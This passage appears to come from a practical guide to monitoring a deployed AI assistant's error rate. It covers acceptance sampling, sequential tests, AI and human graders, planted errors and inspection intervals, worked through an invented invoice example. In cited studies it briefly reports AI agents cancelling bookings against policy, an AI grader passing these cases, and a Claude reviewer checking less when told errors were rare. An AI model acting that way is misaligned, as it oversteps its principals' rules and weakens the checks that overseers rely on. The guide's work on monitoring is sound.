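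### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

ISO 2859-1, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the civilian successor to the military standard. Vandenbemden (2026) traces its history in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, a column for quality inspectors. Like its predecessor, the standard gives tables of sample sizes and permitted errors, and rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Inspectors begin with normal inspection. Tightened inspection makes a batch harder to pass, usually by allowing fewer errors in a sample of the same size, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. The chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows when to switch.

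| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened to no further sampling | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A running score for good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |

The older military version also requires a steady production rate for reduced inspection, and inspectors return to the normal level if production becomes irregular. An AI vendor's update is a comparable disturbance, so the firm should return to normal inspection after every update, however good the earlier results were.

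According to ISO (2006), the switch from normal to tightened inspection is what maintains adequate protection over a series of batches. In the invoice example, a system with a 2% error rate fails only a quarter of rounds under the 300-item plan. But it has a 38% chance of failing at least two of the first five, compared with about 0.1% for a system at its normal 1%. Under tightened inspection, the firm could keep the 300 items and lower the alarm threshold to six errors. A system at 2% would then fail 56% of rounds and have less than a 2% chance of passing five in a row. A system at 1% would fail 8% of rounds and pass five in a row about 65% of the time, so it would usually return to normal inspection fairly soon.

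Reduced inspection could sample 120 items and raise an alarm at four errors. It would cost $240 a round instead of $600 and would still detect a shared fault 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 3% of normal rounds.

The standard's acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the worst average error rate that inspectors regard as satisfactory over a long series of batches, and the plans are designed to accept most batches at that rate. If the invoice firm entered its tolerated 2% as the AQL, the plan would usually pass a system making 2% errors. The normal rate of 1% is the better choice. The older standard also states that an AQL doesn't entitle a supplier to deliver any defective item, and the same applies to an AI vendor whose errors stay within the limit.

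The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip randomly chosen batches after consistently good results. This suits a supplier whose quality changes slowly, but it is riskier for a language model that may change suddenly, because a skipped batch could be the first after a bad update.

The standard is meant for one producer using one process. If there are several, inspectors should apply it to each separately. The 50 invoice offices count as one process as long as they share a model and a prompt. If half of them moved to another vendor, the firm would need two series of inspections.

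### Full checking after every error

Batches don't suit work that arrives continuously very well. In 1943, Harold Dodge, an American pioneer of quality control, published a plan for production lines that doesn't need them. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are right, then checks only a fraction *f*, chosen at random. As soon as one of those is wrong, the inspector goes back to checking everything.

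The amount of checking therefore adjusts itself to the error rate. One full cycle shows by how much. At an error rate p, it takes on average (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ) items to get i right in a row. After that, 1/(fp) items go by on average before the inspector finds an error, and the inspector checks 1/p of them. Dividing the items checked in both phases by the total gives the share checked in the long run:

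share checked = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

With f = 5% and i = 50, at a 1% error rate the inspector checks about 65 items in the first phase and 100 of the 2,000 in the second, or 8% of the total. At a 5% error rate, the inspector checks about 240 items in the first phase and 20 of the 400 in the second, or 41% of the total.

If the inspector also corrects every error found, the share of items still wrong after inspection peaks at about 3% with these settings. This peak occurs when the original error rate is just under 5%. At higher rates, the inspector checks so much of the work that fewer errors remain.

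This limit assumes that the process is in "statistical control", which Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as a constant chance of error that is independent from one item to the next. AI systems often violate that condition, because faults come and go. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without it, but that limit can be very different. If a process made no errors while the inspector checked every item, then only errors once sampling began, an average of 19 wrong items would get through before the inspector checked one. Including the 50 good items before them and the one the inspector catches, that is 19 errors in 70 items, or 27%.

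Dodge's plan would be too expensive for the invoice firm with these settings. Checking 8% of 10,000 replies costs $1,600 a day, four times the cost of all the normal errors. The plan would also lose one of its benefits, because the replies have already gone out and the inspector can only send corrections. If the firm set f at 0.5%, it would check about 82 replies a day normally and about 610 during a shared fault. The firm could afford that, but the checks would catch only about 6% of the errors during the fault, so the plan would mainly serve as an alarm, triggered by a rise in the inspectors' workload. The original settings make more sense where an error costs much more than a check, or in the first days of a new deployment, when nobody yet knows the error rate.

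### Looking at the results at any time

Inspectors don't always have to finish a sample. If the eighth error turns up at the 150th reply, they already know the batch has failed. ISO 2859-1 also has double and multiple plans, in which they check a small first sample and draw another only if the first is inconclusive.

Repeatedly checking a running total and stopping whenever it seems bad is less safe, because each look is another chance for a false alarm. The invoice firm's false-alarm risk is about 1.15% per round, so it has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 52 rounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem on simulated data, using a standard statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they looked once, at a sample size chosen beforehand.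 When they recalculated it repeatedly as up to 1,000 items arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among all the looks fixes this, but makes the test slow to detect real faults.

Their own method uses bounds that remain valid however often someone checks the results. It calculates an upper bound on the normal error rate from a sample of work done under normal conditions. As new graded items arrive, it updates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the user sets, even if monitoring never stops. The method also works when grades arrive late, and it can use a fixed limit, such as a 2% error rate, instead of a comparison with past work.

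Unlike an alarm that responds to any change in the inputs, the test ignores harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits to one side consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the 10 percentage points they allowed, although it was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

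For answers that are simply right or wrong, a basic version of the idea fits in a spreadsheet. The invoice firm starts with a score of 1. For each wrong reply, it multiplies the score by 5, because an error is five times as likely at a 5% error rate as at 1%. For each right reply, it multiplies by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. At a 1% error rate, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1

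A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a one in 100 chance of reaching 100. The firm can therefore check the score after every reply and raise the alarm when it reaches 100, with a false-alarm risk of no more than 1%. During a shared fault, the alarm takes about 125 replies on average, less than half the fixed sample. However, with a maximum of 300 replies, inspectors would miss a shared fault somewhat more often than under the fixed plan.

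The score needs to be reset from time to time. After 1,000 normal replies, it will typically have fallen so far that it would take hundreds of extra replies to rise again after a new fault. Averages have the same weakness. If the error rate is 1% for 40 rounds and then jumps to 5%, the average since the beginning doesn't pass 2% until 14 rounds later. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one solution, which is to start a new test at every step and keep the old ones running. This weakens the guarantee. With a 1% risk of a false alarm for each test, the guarantee is only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 steps. For a test of this kind, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detecting a change is shorter the more harmful the change is. That suits a low-criticality role, where a small fault also takes longer to reach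 the error limit.

Human grades are the expensive part of all these methods, and researchers have recently tried to use fewer of them. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human grades with many from an AI model. Suppose an AI grader marks 3,000 invoice replies and calls 3% of them wrong. Clerks and the AI grader both check another 300, of which the grader calls ten wrong and the clerks five. The grader's error rate for these shared replies is 1.7 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 3% gives an estimate of 1.3%. As long as the human grades are right, this correction removes the AI grader's bias on average, however bad the grader is, though a better grader makes the estimate more precise.

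In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, using one true answer and 15 machine-made ones at each step. From step 200 they gave it questions it could not answer, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at around step 500, and a test that used only the true answers did so at around step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at about step 450 on average, compared with step 509 with the weakest grader they tried.

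These gains are modest, since most of the delay remained. The experiments also allowed a false-alarm risk of up to 25%, and a stricter setting would have made every method slower. A firm that already has an AI grader might as well use it this way, but it should expect to still need its clerks. Some methods use no human grades. Zhang and colleagues tested one from 2025, by Schirmer and colleagues, on images that gradually became noisier, and it never raised the alarm during the experiment. It also relies on assumptions about the grading model's error rates that are hard to check. Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2025 approach by Timans and colleagues that looks for a high current error rate instead of a high average, which may be more useful to a firm worried about sudden faults.

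### Certificates based on sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (April 2026) propose making sampling the basis for certifying AI systems before use. They point out that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe without specifying an acceptable failure rate. Under their proposal, a public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers would then sample the system's behaviour within that range and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass if that bound were no higher than the rate set by the authority.

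The proposal relies mostly on existing statistical methods and adds a fixed order for the steps. The authority has to publish the acceptable error rate before anyone measures the system, so nobody can adjust the rate to fit the result. Anyone can later repeat the test with the same two settings and confirm or refute the certificate. After a significant update, testers sample the system again, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. A firm can follow the same procedure for a minor system by writing down its tolerated error rate and sampling plan before it looks at any replies.

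The proposed measurement is less suitable. Testers start from inputs that the system handles correctly, alter them slightly, and estimate how often the alterations cause a mistake. This measures how stable the system is but leaves out the queries it already got wrong. The calculation also assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution. Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails when testers add typing errors to a language model's input. In one comparison the estimates were still within about 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee doesn't hold without a normal distribution.

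Their case study of an automatic braking system describes the procedure and does not test a real product. They set a limit of one failure in a billion hours and say that developers can calculate the necessary sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, that formula gives about 2.3 billion billion samples. Even for modest requirements, it gives larger samples than necessary. If a system has 1% errors in its sample, the formula requires about 15,000 items to show at 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 2%. The acceptance plan that distinguishes the same two rates needs 1,335, because it takes into account that each item is either right or wrong and that errors are rare.

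## Grading the sampled work

A sample of 300 replies is no use to the firm until someone decides which of them are wrong. A clerk can do this, or another AI model, or the firm can wait to see what happens. In the invoice example, whose figures are invented, the three compare roughly like this:

| Grader | Cost per reply | Delay | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $2 | Hours | Misses errors because they are rare |
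| AI model | Often under a cent | Minutes | Passes fluent wrong answers, or fails right ones |
| Later outcome | Little, if the firm already keeps the record | Days or weeks | Reveals only some errors, and other causes can affect it |

Human graders are the usual standard, but they don't always agree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people graded 120 conversations between AI agents and simulated airline and retail customers. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but only 65% of the time on whether it had followed company policy. A meeting to settle the criteria raised agreement on policy to 74%. A firm should therefore ask its graders narrow questions. Two clerks may well disagree about whether a reply was helpful, but they will rarely disagree about whether its payment date matches the record.

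AI graders are far cheaper. Im paid $5.10, about a quarter of a cent per conversation, for a small model to read 2,160 conversations twice each along with the company's policy.

### How accurate AI graders are

AI graders tend to do better when they can compare an answer with a correct one. In *SkillForge* (2026), an AI grader compared technical support replies with an expert's reply and agreed with two experts' consensus over 90% of the time. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%.

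Im's AI grader had no correct answer to compare with, and it passed nearly everything. Im's figures imply that people would have marked about 43% of the conversations as wrong, and that the grader caught only about 8% of those. When the grader read a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time, so repeating the grading would not have revealed the problem.

In 11 of the human-graded conversations, the agent changed a record against policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The AI grader passed all 11, and a stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule that used no AI caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one.

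An AI grader can misjudge work even when it has the correct answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish professional exam. It still marked AI-written papers more generously than the examiners did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the examiners had found. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), however, found AI graders about as accurate as a human grader, or better, on two computer science exams.

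The invoice firm therefore needs to test an AI grader on the firm's own work, and on replies its assistant wrote. *BenGER* (2026) found that AI and human scores for German legal answers matched less closely when an AI had written the answers. The correlation for the correctness of the result fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

Agreement with experts is a poor measure of a grader when errors are rare. If 1% of replies are wrong, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 99% of the time.

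An AI grader may also flag errors that no one acts on. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's assistant, which takes orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers found 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic quality check had failed none of the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI grader recorded a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the grader filed almost all the problems with carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use those scores, and failed a conversation only if the software crashed or broke a fixed rule.

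### Waiting for the outcome

Later outcomes, such as the payments on a bank statement, can reveal errors that graders miss. But if the assistant promises a payment three weeks ahead, the statement will arrive long after the firm's ten-day limit for a shared fault has passed. So outcomes are more useful for checking the graders than for raising an alarm.

Outcome measures can also mislead. Many customer support teams track the share of queries they resolve without a human agent, or how likely customers are to recommend the service. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) points out that a team may pass hard cases and frustrated customers to people, leaving the AI with the easy ones. The AI's scores would then improve without its answers getting any better.

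### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of right replies that it passes. The share of all replies that it flags is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

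true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests. Suppose that an AI grader flags 3% of the invoice replies and has a sensitivity of 80%. The result then depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected error rate |
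|---|---|
| 97% | 0% |
| 98% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 2.5% |

At a specificity of 97%, false alarms would account for every flag. At 99%, the corrected rate would exceed the tolerated 2%. Sensitivity matters less. Lowering it from 80% to 60%, with specificity held at 98%, would raise the corrected rate only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

The firm therefore has to measure the grader's accuracy before it can interpret the grades. To estimate a specificity of about 98% to within half a percentage point, it would need about 3,000 correct replies graded by clerks as well as by the AI. At $2 each, that costs $6,000, ten times as much as an ordinary inspection round. The firm can reuse the measurement until the grader or the kind of work changes.

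Without this correction, the figures can be badly wrong. In a normal round of 300 replies, the AI grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag about eight, although only three of the 300 would be wrong. If the firm kept its alarm threshold at eight errors, about 60% of normal rounds would trigger a false alarm. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* had a specificity of only 85%, so at a true error rate of 1% it would flag about 16% of replies.

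*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a GPT-5.4 classifier that decided whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 test pairs, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction assumes both figures hold for all 65,704 pairs in the study. The specificity comes from 94 pairs, three of which the classifier got wrong, so the true value could be from about 91% to 99%. That range would be too wide for the correction to detect a 1% error rate.

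The correction becomes unstable if sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). For Im's grader they add up to about 104%, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate would move the corrected rate by more than 20 points. If a grader flags nothing, as with the ordering assistant's quality check, the formula cannot recover the errors.

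Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared two ways to use a fixed number of human grades. One is to estimate the error rate directly from them. The other is to use them to measure an AI grader's accuracy, then correct its verdicts on a very large set of answers. Assuming the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed about 85% for the second method to be more precise when half the answers are wrong, and 99% when 1% are wrong. None of the seven AI graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, was good enough to beat human grading alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark.

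### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more economical way to combine the two kinds of grade. The earlier example, in which 300 replies graded by both clerks and an AI corrected the AI's error rate for another 3,000, was a simple case of it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form, which for error rates is

estimate = λ × A + (H − λ × a)

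A is the share of the large set that the AI marks wrong. H and a are the shares of the human-graded sample that people and the AI, respectively, mark wrong. The weight λ sets how much the AI's grades count. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human grades, and at λ = 1 it is A minus the AI's excess over the human grades, a − H. Any weight fixed in advance removes the AI's bias on average.

The weight does affect precision, and λ = 1 is a poor choice when errors are rare. For the AI grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and a true error rate of 1%, false alarms at λ = 1 would add so much noise that 300 human grades would give only the precision of about 140 used alone. The best weight is the covariance of the human and AI grades divided by the variance of the AI grades, which is about 0.29 here.

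According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using the AI's grades reduces the number of human grades needed by about R², the share of the variation in human grades that the AI's grades explain. This rule comes from a formula tested in simulations, so it gives an expected gain, not one that a firm has achieved. For the invoice grader, R² is about 22% at a true error rate of 1%, so 300 human grades would be worth about 385. During a shared fault, when the firm most needs a good estimate, R² rises to 52% and the same 300 grades would be worth about 625, using the best weight for that error rate.

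The human grades must come from the same period as the AI grader's. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the error rate differs between the two sets. Suppose the firm found that the AI grader flagged 2.8% of replies in a normal month, when 1% were wrong, an excess of 1.8 points. If a shared fault then raised the true error rate to 5%, the grader would flag 5.9%, and subtracting the old excess would give 4.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 5%, because it requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

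### Choosing which replies people read

The AI's verdicts can also help the firm decide which replies its clerks should read. Suppose the AI grades 3,000 replies and flags 83, of which 24 are wrong, while six of the 2,917 it passes are also wrong. Clerks could check all 83 flagged replies and a random 217 of the others, counting each error among the 217 as about 13. This would estimate the error rate more precisely than having clerks grade 850 replies chosen at random, at the same cost of $600.

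Most of that gain comes from not counting the AI's false alarms as errors. The firm still needs the 217 randomly sampled items, because without them it would never learn what the AI misses. These items usually contain no errors, and the estimate is then 0.8%. A single error among them raises it to about 1.25%.

More elaborate methods choose each item according to how uncertain the AI is about it. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) found that these methods need accurate uncertainty estimates, which are hard to get for a new task. A simpler policy of sending a fixed share of items to the more expensive grader still did substantially better than the baselines in every experiment. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) likewise advises starting with a simple human-graded sample organised by the AI's scores, and adding further correction only if the improvement is worth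 its full cost.

### What human graders miss

Checking mostly correct work makes people worse at finding errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the experiment that first showed this low-prevalence effect in visual search, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other items just as well but want more evidence before they report one. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

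The 30% miss rate is only a rough guide for the invoice firm, because comparing a reply with a payment record is different from searching an image. But the firm's normal error rate is also 1%. If clerks missed 30% of wrong replies, the chance of detecting a shared fault by checking 300 replies would fall from 98% to 83%.

People may also accept an AI's verdict too easily. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked labels that an AI had assigned. They had a weak tendency to report fewer errors, which saved them work. Those with more negative attitudes towards AI made more unnecessary corrections but were more accurate overall. Bonuses for the best performers made little difference. The firm can largely avoid this problem by having clerks record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

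AI reviewers can also become less careful when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions put the share at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief. The firm should therefore leave the expected error rate out of an AI grader's instructions.

### Planted errors

Airports check their baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), the software tells screeners at once when they have found a planted image, and screeners whose monthly scores are too low have to retrain. Many countries require this system, although the planted images sometimes look unrealistic, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*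 (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. With planted targets mixed in, they found 75.6% of the real ones, compared with 68.0% without them. In another experiment, the benefit was largest for the letter the researchers planted most often, and there was no benefit for a letter they never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the commonly planted letter.

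Other evidence on planted errors is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, according to its title, that planting errors did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which short bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also caused more false alarms. Planted errors are therefore better supported as a way to measure graders than as a way to improve them.

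Planted errors help the invoice firm measure its clerks' sensitivity, because a normal sample of 300 replies contains only about three errors, far too few for the purpose. The firm could add ten altered replies to each round for $20. If clerks caught 40 of the 50 planted errors over five rounds, their sensitivity would be between about 66% and 90%, with 95% confidence. The firm could test its AI grader on the same replies. It could also check whether clerks catch fewer planted errors late in a session, which would suggest fatigue. It has to remove the planted replies before it calculates the error rate.

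The planted errors should include every kind of mistake that matters and be as hard to spot as real ones. If they are too obvious, the firm will overestimate its graders. The firm should tell clerks which planted errors they missed, but not confirm every ordinary reply they correctly passed. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect, probably because it repeatedly reminds people how rare the targets are.

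### Errors that no grader recognises

A test with planted errors covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, but Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when reviews are combined. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper.

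Omissions are easy to overlook because a grader normally checks what a reply contains. The invoice assistant might correctly say that a payment is on hold but not that the supplier has to send an order number to release it. To find such gaps, a clerk could answer a few of the sampled queries before reading the assistant's replies, then compare the two.

Having a second person grade the same sample can help estimate how many faults the first one missed. In the ordering assistant study, two people separately checked 80 conversations. One flagged 15 as faulty and the other flagged 9, with 8 flagged by both. If they found faults independently and all the faults were equally easy to find, the total would be about 15 × 9 / 8, or 17, which is one more than the 16 they flagged between them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how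 many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same faults, and it leaves out faults that neither could recognise. An AI grader trained on much the same data as the assistant is likely to share some of its blind spots.

A larger sample doesn't help with errors that graders can't recognise. If the invoice firm's normal error rate is 1% and half of those errors are of a kind that no grader recognises, a sample of 300 replies will show an error rate of about 0.5% on average. A sample of 300,000 will also show about 0.5%, with a margin of error of only 0.03 percentage points, so the firm will be more confident in the wrong figure. Any grader that relies on the payment record will miss a wrong date in it, and only an outside source, such as the bank statement or the supplier, would reveal the error.

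## Setting the inspection interval and acting on the result

A graded sample describes only the replies sent before it was drawn. A fault that begins afterwards runs until the next inspection, so the interval between inspections largely determines how many errors the fault can cause. A firm can set the interval by minimising its average costs or by working back from the most errors it will accept. The two methods give very different answers in the invoice example, whose figures are invented.

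### The cheapest interval on average

Let c be the cost of one inspection, a the average number of faults per day, d the extra loss per day while a fault lasts, and T the number of days between inspections. Inspections then cost c/T a day. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two inspections, so on average it lasts half an interval, T/2, before anyone can find it. The average cost per day is

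c/T + adT/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + ad/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c / (ad))

Repair time adds the same amount at any interval, so it doesn't affect which interval is best. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, derives this formula and notes that it has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock.

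The invoice firm pays $600 to check 300 replies, has one shared fault in ten years, and loses an extra $1,600 a day while the fault lasts. The formula gives an inspection interval of about 52 days. The chapter's more exact equation changes this by only about three hours.

The inspection interval depends on how often shared faults occur. It would be 165 days at a rate of one shared fault a century, and 25 days at one every 2.3 years. Shared faults are too rare for the firm to estimate the rate from its own records.

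### What the error limit allows

With an inspection every 52 days and a three-day repair, a shared fault could last 55 days and cause 27,500 errors, more than five times the 5,000 that the firm accepts. To stay within the limit, the interval and the repair time together must not exceed the time the fault takes to reach it:

T ≤ L/m − r

Here L is the error limit, m the number of errors per day during a fault, and r the number of days from the alarm until the errors stop. At 500 errors a day, the invoice firm reaches its limit of 5,000 in ten days. Repair takes three of those days, so the firm has to inspect weekly. It can use this formula without knowing the rate of shared faults. The limit sets the interval unless there are more than five shared faults a year, in which case the average-cost formula gives an interval shorter than a week.

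Maintenance engineers set inspection intervals by minimising cost, by capping risk, or by doing both. For a standby generator, *Inspection Policies* calculates the cheapest interval and, separately, the longest interval that keeps the chance that the generator is broken when the power fails below a chosen limit. For hidden failures in aircraft, such as a dead alarm, Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues minimise maintenance costs while keeping risk below a cap.

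Weekly inspection has almost no margin. The ten-day figure holds only if few ordinary errors are outstanding when the fault begins, so clerks have to correct these errors as suppliers report them. If 2,000 were outstanding, the firm would have to inspect every three days. Inspectors also miss about one shared fault in 50 at the first inspection, and a missed fault would run for up to 17 days and cause up to 8,500 errors.

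Weekly inspection is also expensive, at about $31,300 a year compared with $4,200 for an inspection every 52 days, and it reduces the average yearly loss from undetected shared faults by only about $3,600. The firm therefore pays a net cost of about $23,500 a year to avoid a rare bad event. That makes sense if exceeding 5,000 errors would do harm that the $4 estimate leaves out, such as suppliers refusing to deliver. If it would only cost money, the firm should raise the limit or find a cheaper way to meet it. Shortening the repair from three days to one would allow an inspection every nine days and save about $7,000 a year. Checking 120 replies a week instead of 300 would save more, but would detect a shared fault only 86% of the time.

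### Staggered inspection

When several deployments share a fault, inspectors can find it in any of them, so they don't have to inspect every deployment at once. Suppose the firm can check only 300 replies every four weeks. It could take six from each of the 50 offices on one day, or inspect a quarter of the offices each week, checking about 75 replies each time.

| | All offices every four weeks | A quarter of the offices each week |
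|---|---|---|
| Replies per inspection | 300 | 75 |
| Alarm at | 8 errors | 3 errors |
| Chance that one inspection detects a shared fault | 98% | 73% |
| Average time to detection | 15 days | 6 days |
| False alarms | One in seven years | Two a year |

Each weekly inspection is weaker, but the next one comes only seven days later. The price is more false alarms.

Nuclear engineers stagger their tests for the same reason. *Multi-Group Staggered Tests for Highly Redundant Systems* reports that staggering shortens the time that a common-cause failure stays hidden in standby equipment. It describes the ordinary scheme as impracticable for a reactor protection system, because the system has so many redundant parts, and proposes a version that uses several groups. An AI fleet with its logs in one place doesn't have this difficulty, because a computer can draw replies from any office on any day.

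The invoice firm can also stagger the 300 replies it needs each week. If inspectors take six replies from each of ten offices every working day and raise the alarm at three errors in a day's sample, they have a 58% chance of detecting a shared fault in one day, 83% within two days and nearly 99% within five. A normal system would set off a false alarm about one week in nine. Inspectors can use the next day's sample to rule out most of these before anyone changes the assistant.

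Each day's ten offices should be a mixture. If all ten offices that use one country's tax table are inspected on Monday, a fault that appears in the table on Monday evening will stay hidden for a week. If two of them are inspected each day, inspectors will see some of the fault's effects by Tuesday.

Staggering does nothing for local faults. An office whose own price list is out of date still waits for its own turn.

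### Changes that call for an inspection at once

The average-cost formula assumes that faults are equally likely on any day, but many begin with a change such as an update. *Inspection Policies* also covers fault rates that vary over time, for which the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate. If a fault is 25 times as likely in the week after an update as in other weeks, the best interval for that week is a fifth as long, or about ten days instead of 52. In practice it is simpler to inspect as soon as there are enough new replies, which the invoice firm collects in less than a day.

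| Change | What to inspect first |
|---|---|
| New model version | A random sample from the offices that have it |
| New prompt | The kinds of query it mentions, and some that it does not |
| New tool or data source | Replies that used it |
| New group of users | The first replies to that group, as a separate sample |
| Higher volume | Replies from the busiest hours, and the interval itself |

Query volume belongs on the list because the system reaches the limit sooner when volume rises. At 12,500 queries a day, with three days allowed for repair, inspections would have to be five days apart instead of seven.

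Small changes need an inspection as much as large ones. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its programming agent in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, and reversed this 34 days later after users objected. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful, and the company fixed it after 15 days. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

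Customers who called the models directly through the API, the interface for other companies' software, were unaffected. A firm that buys a finished assistant is more exposed, because the vendor can change the prompt, settings and memory without changing the model. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the agent's standing instructions, and says it will more gradually introduce any change that might make the agent less capable. The invoice firm should treat edits to its own prompt the same way, even if it changes only one sentence.

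Before an update, the firm can run its stored test queries through the old and new versions and compare the results. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the new version sends 40 of 300 stored queries to a clerk and the old one sent ten, the measure will be at least 10%, and someone should read the queries whose outcome changed. But the measure will be zero if the new version chooses the same type of outcome for every query but gives wrong dates in its answers. *RADE* pairs it with a check of whether the answers are right, and adds fresh queries to the stored ones.

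The firm should first run the old version twice, because language models don't always give the same answer each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of two OpenAI models in which the same version's answers differed from its earlier ones in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A 5% difference between versions may therefore be only this run-to-run variation.

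### Changes that nobody announces

A firm can inspect a system after a change only if it knows about the change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI providers on what they disclose about changes to models already in service. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version, and only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one described in its safety documents. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. The study did not measure how often models change.

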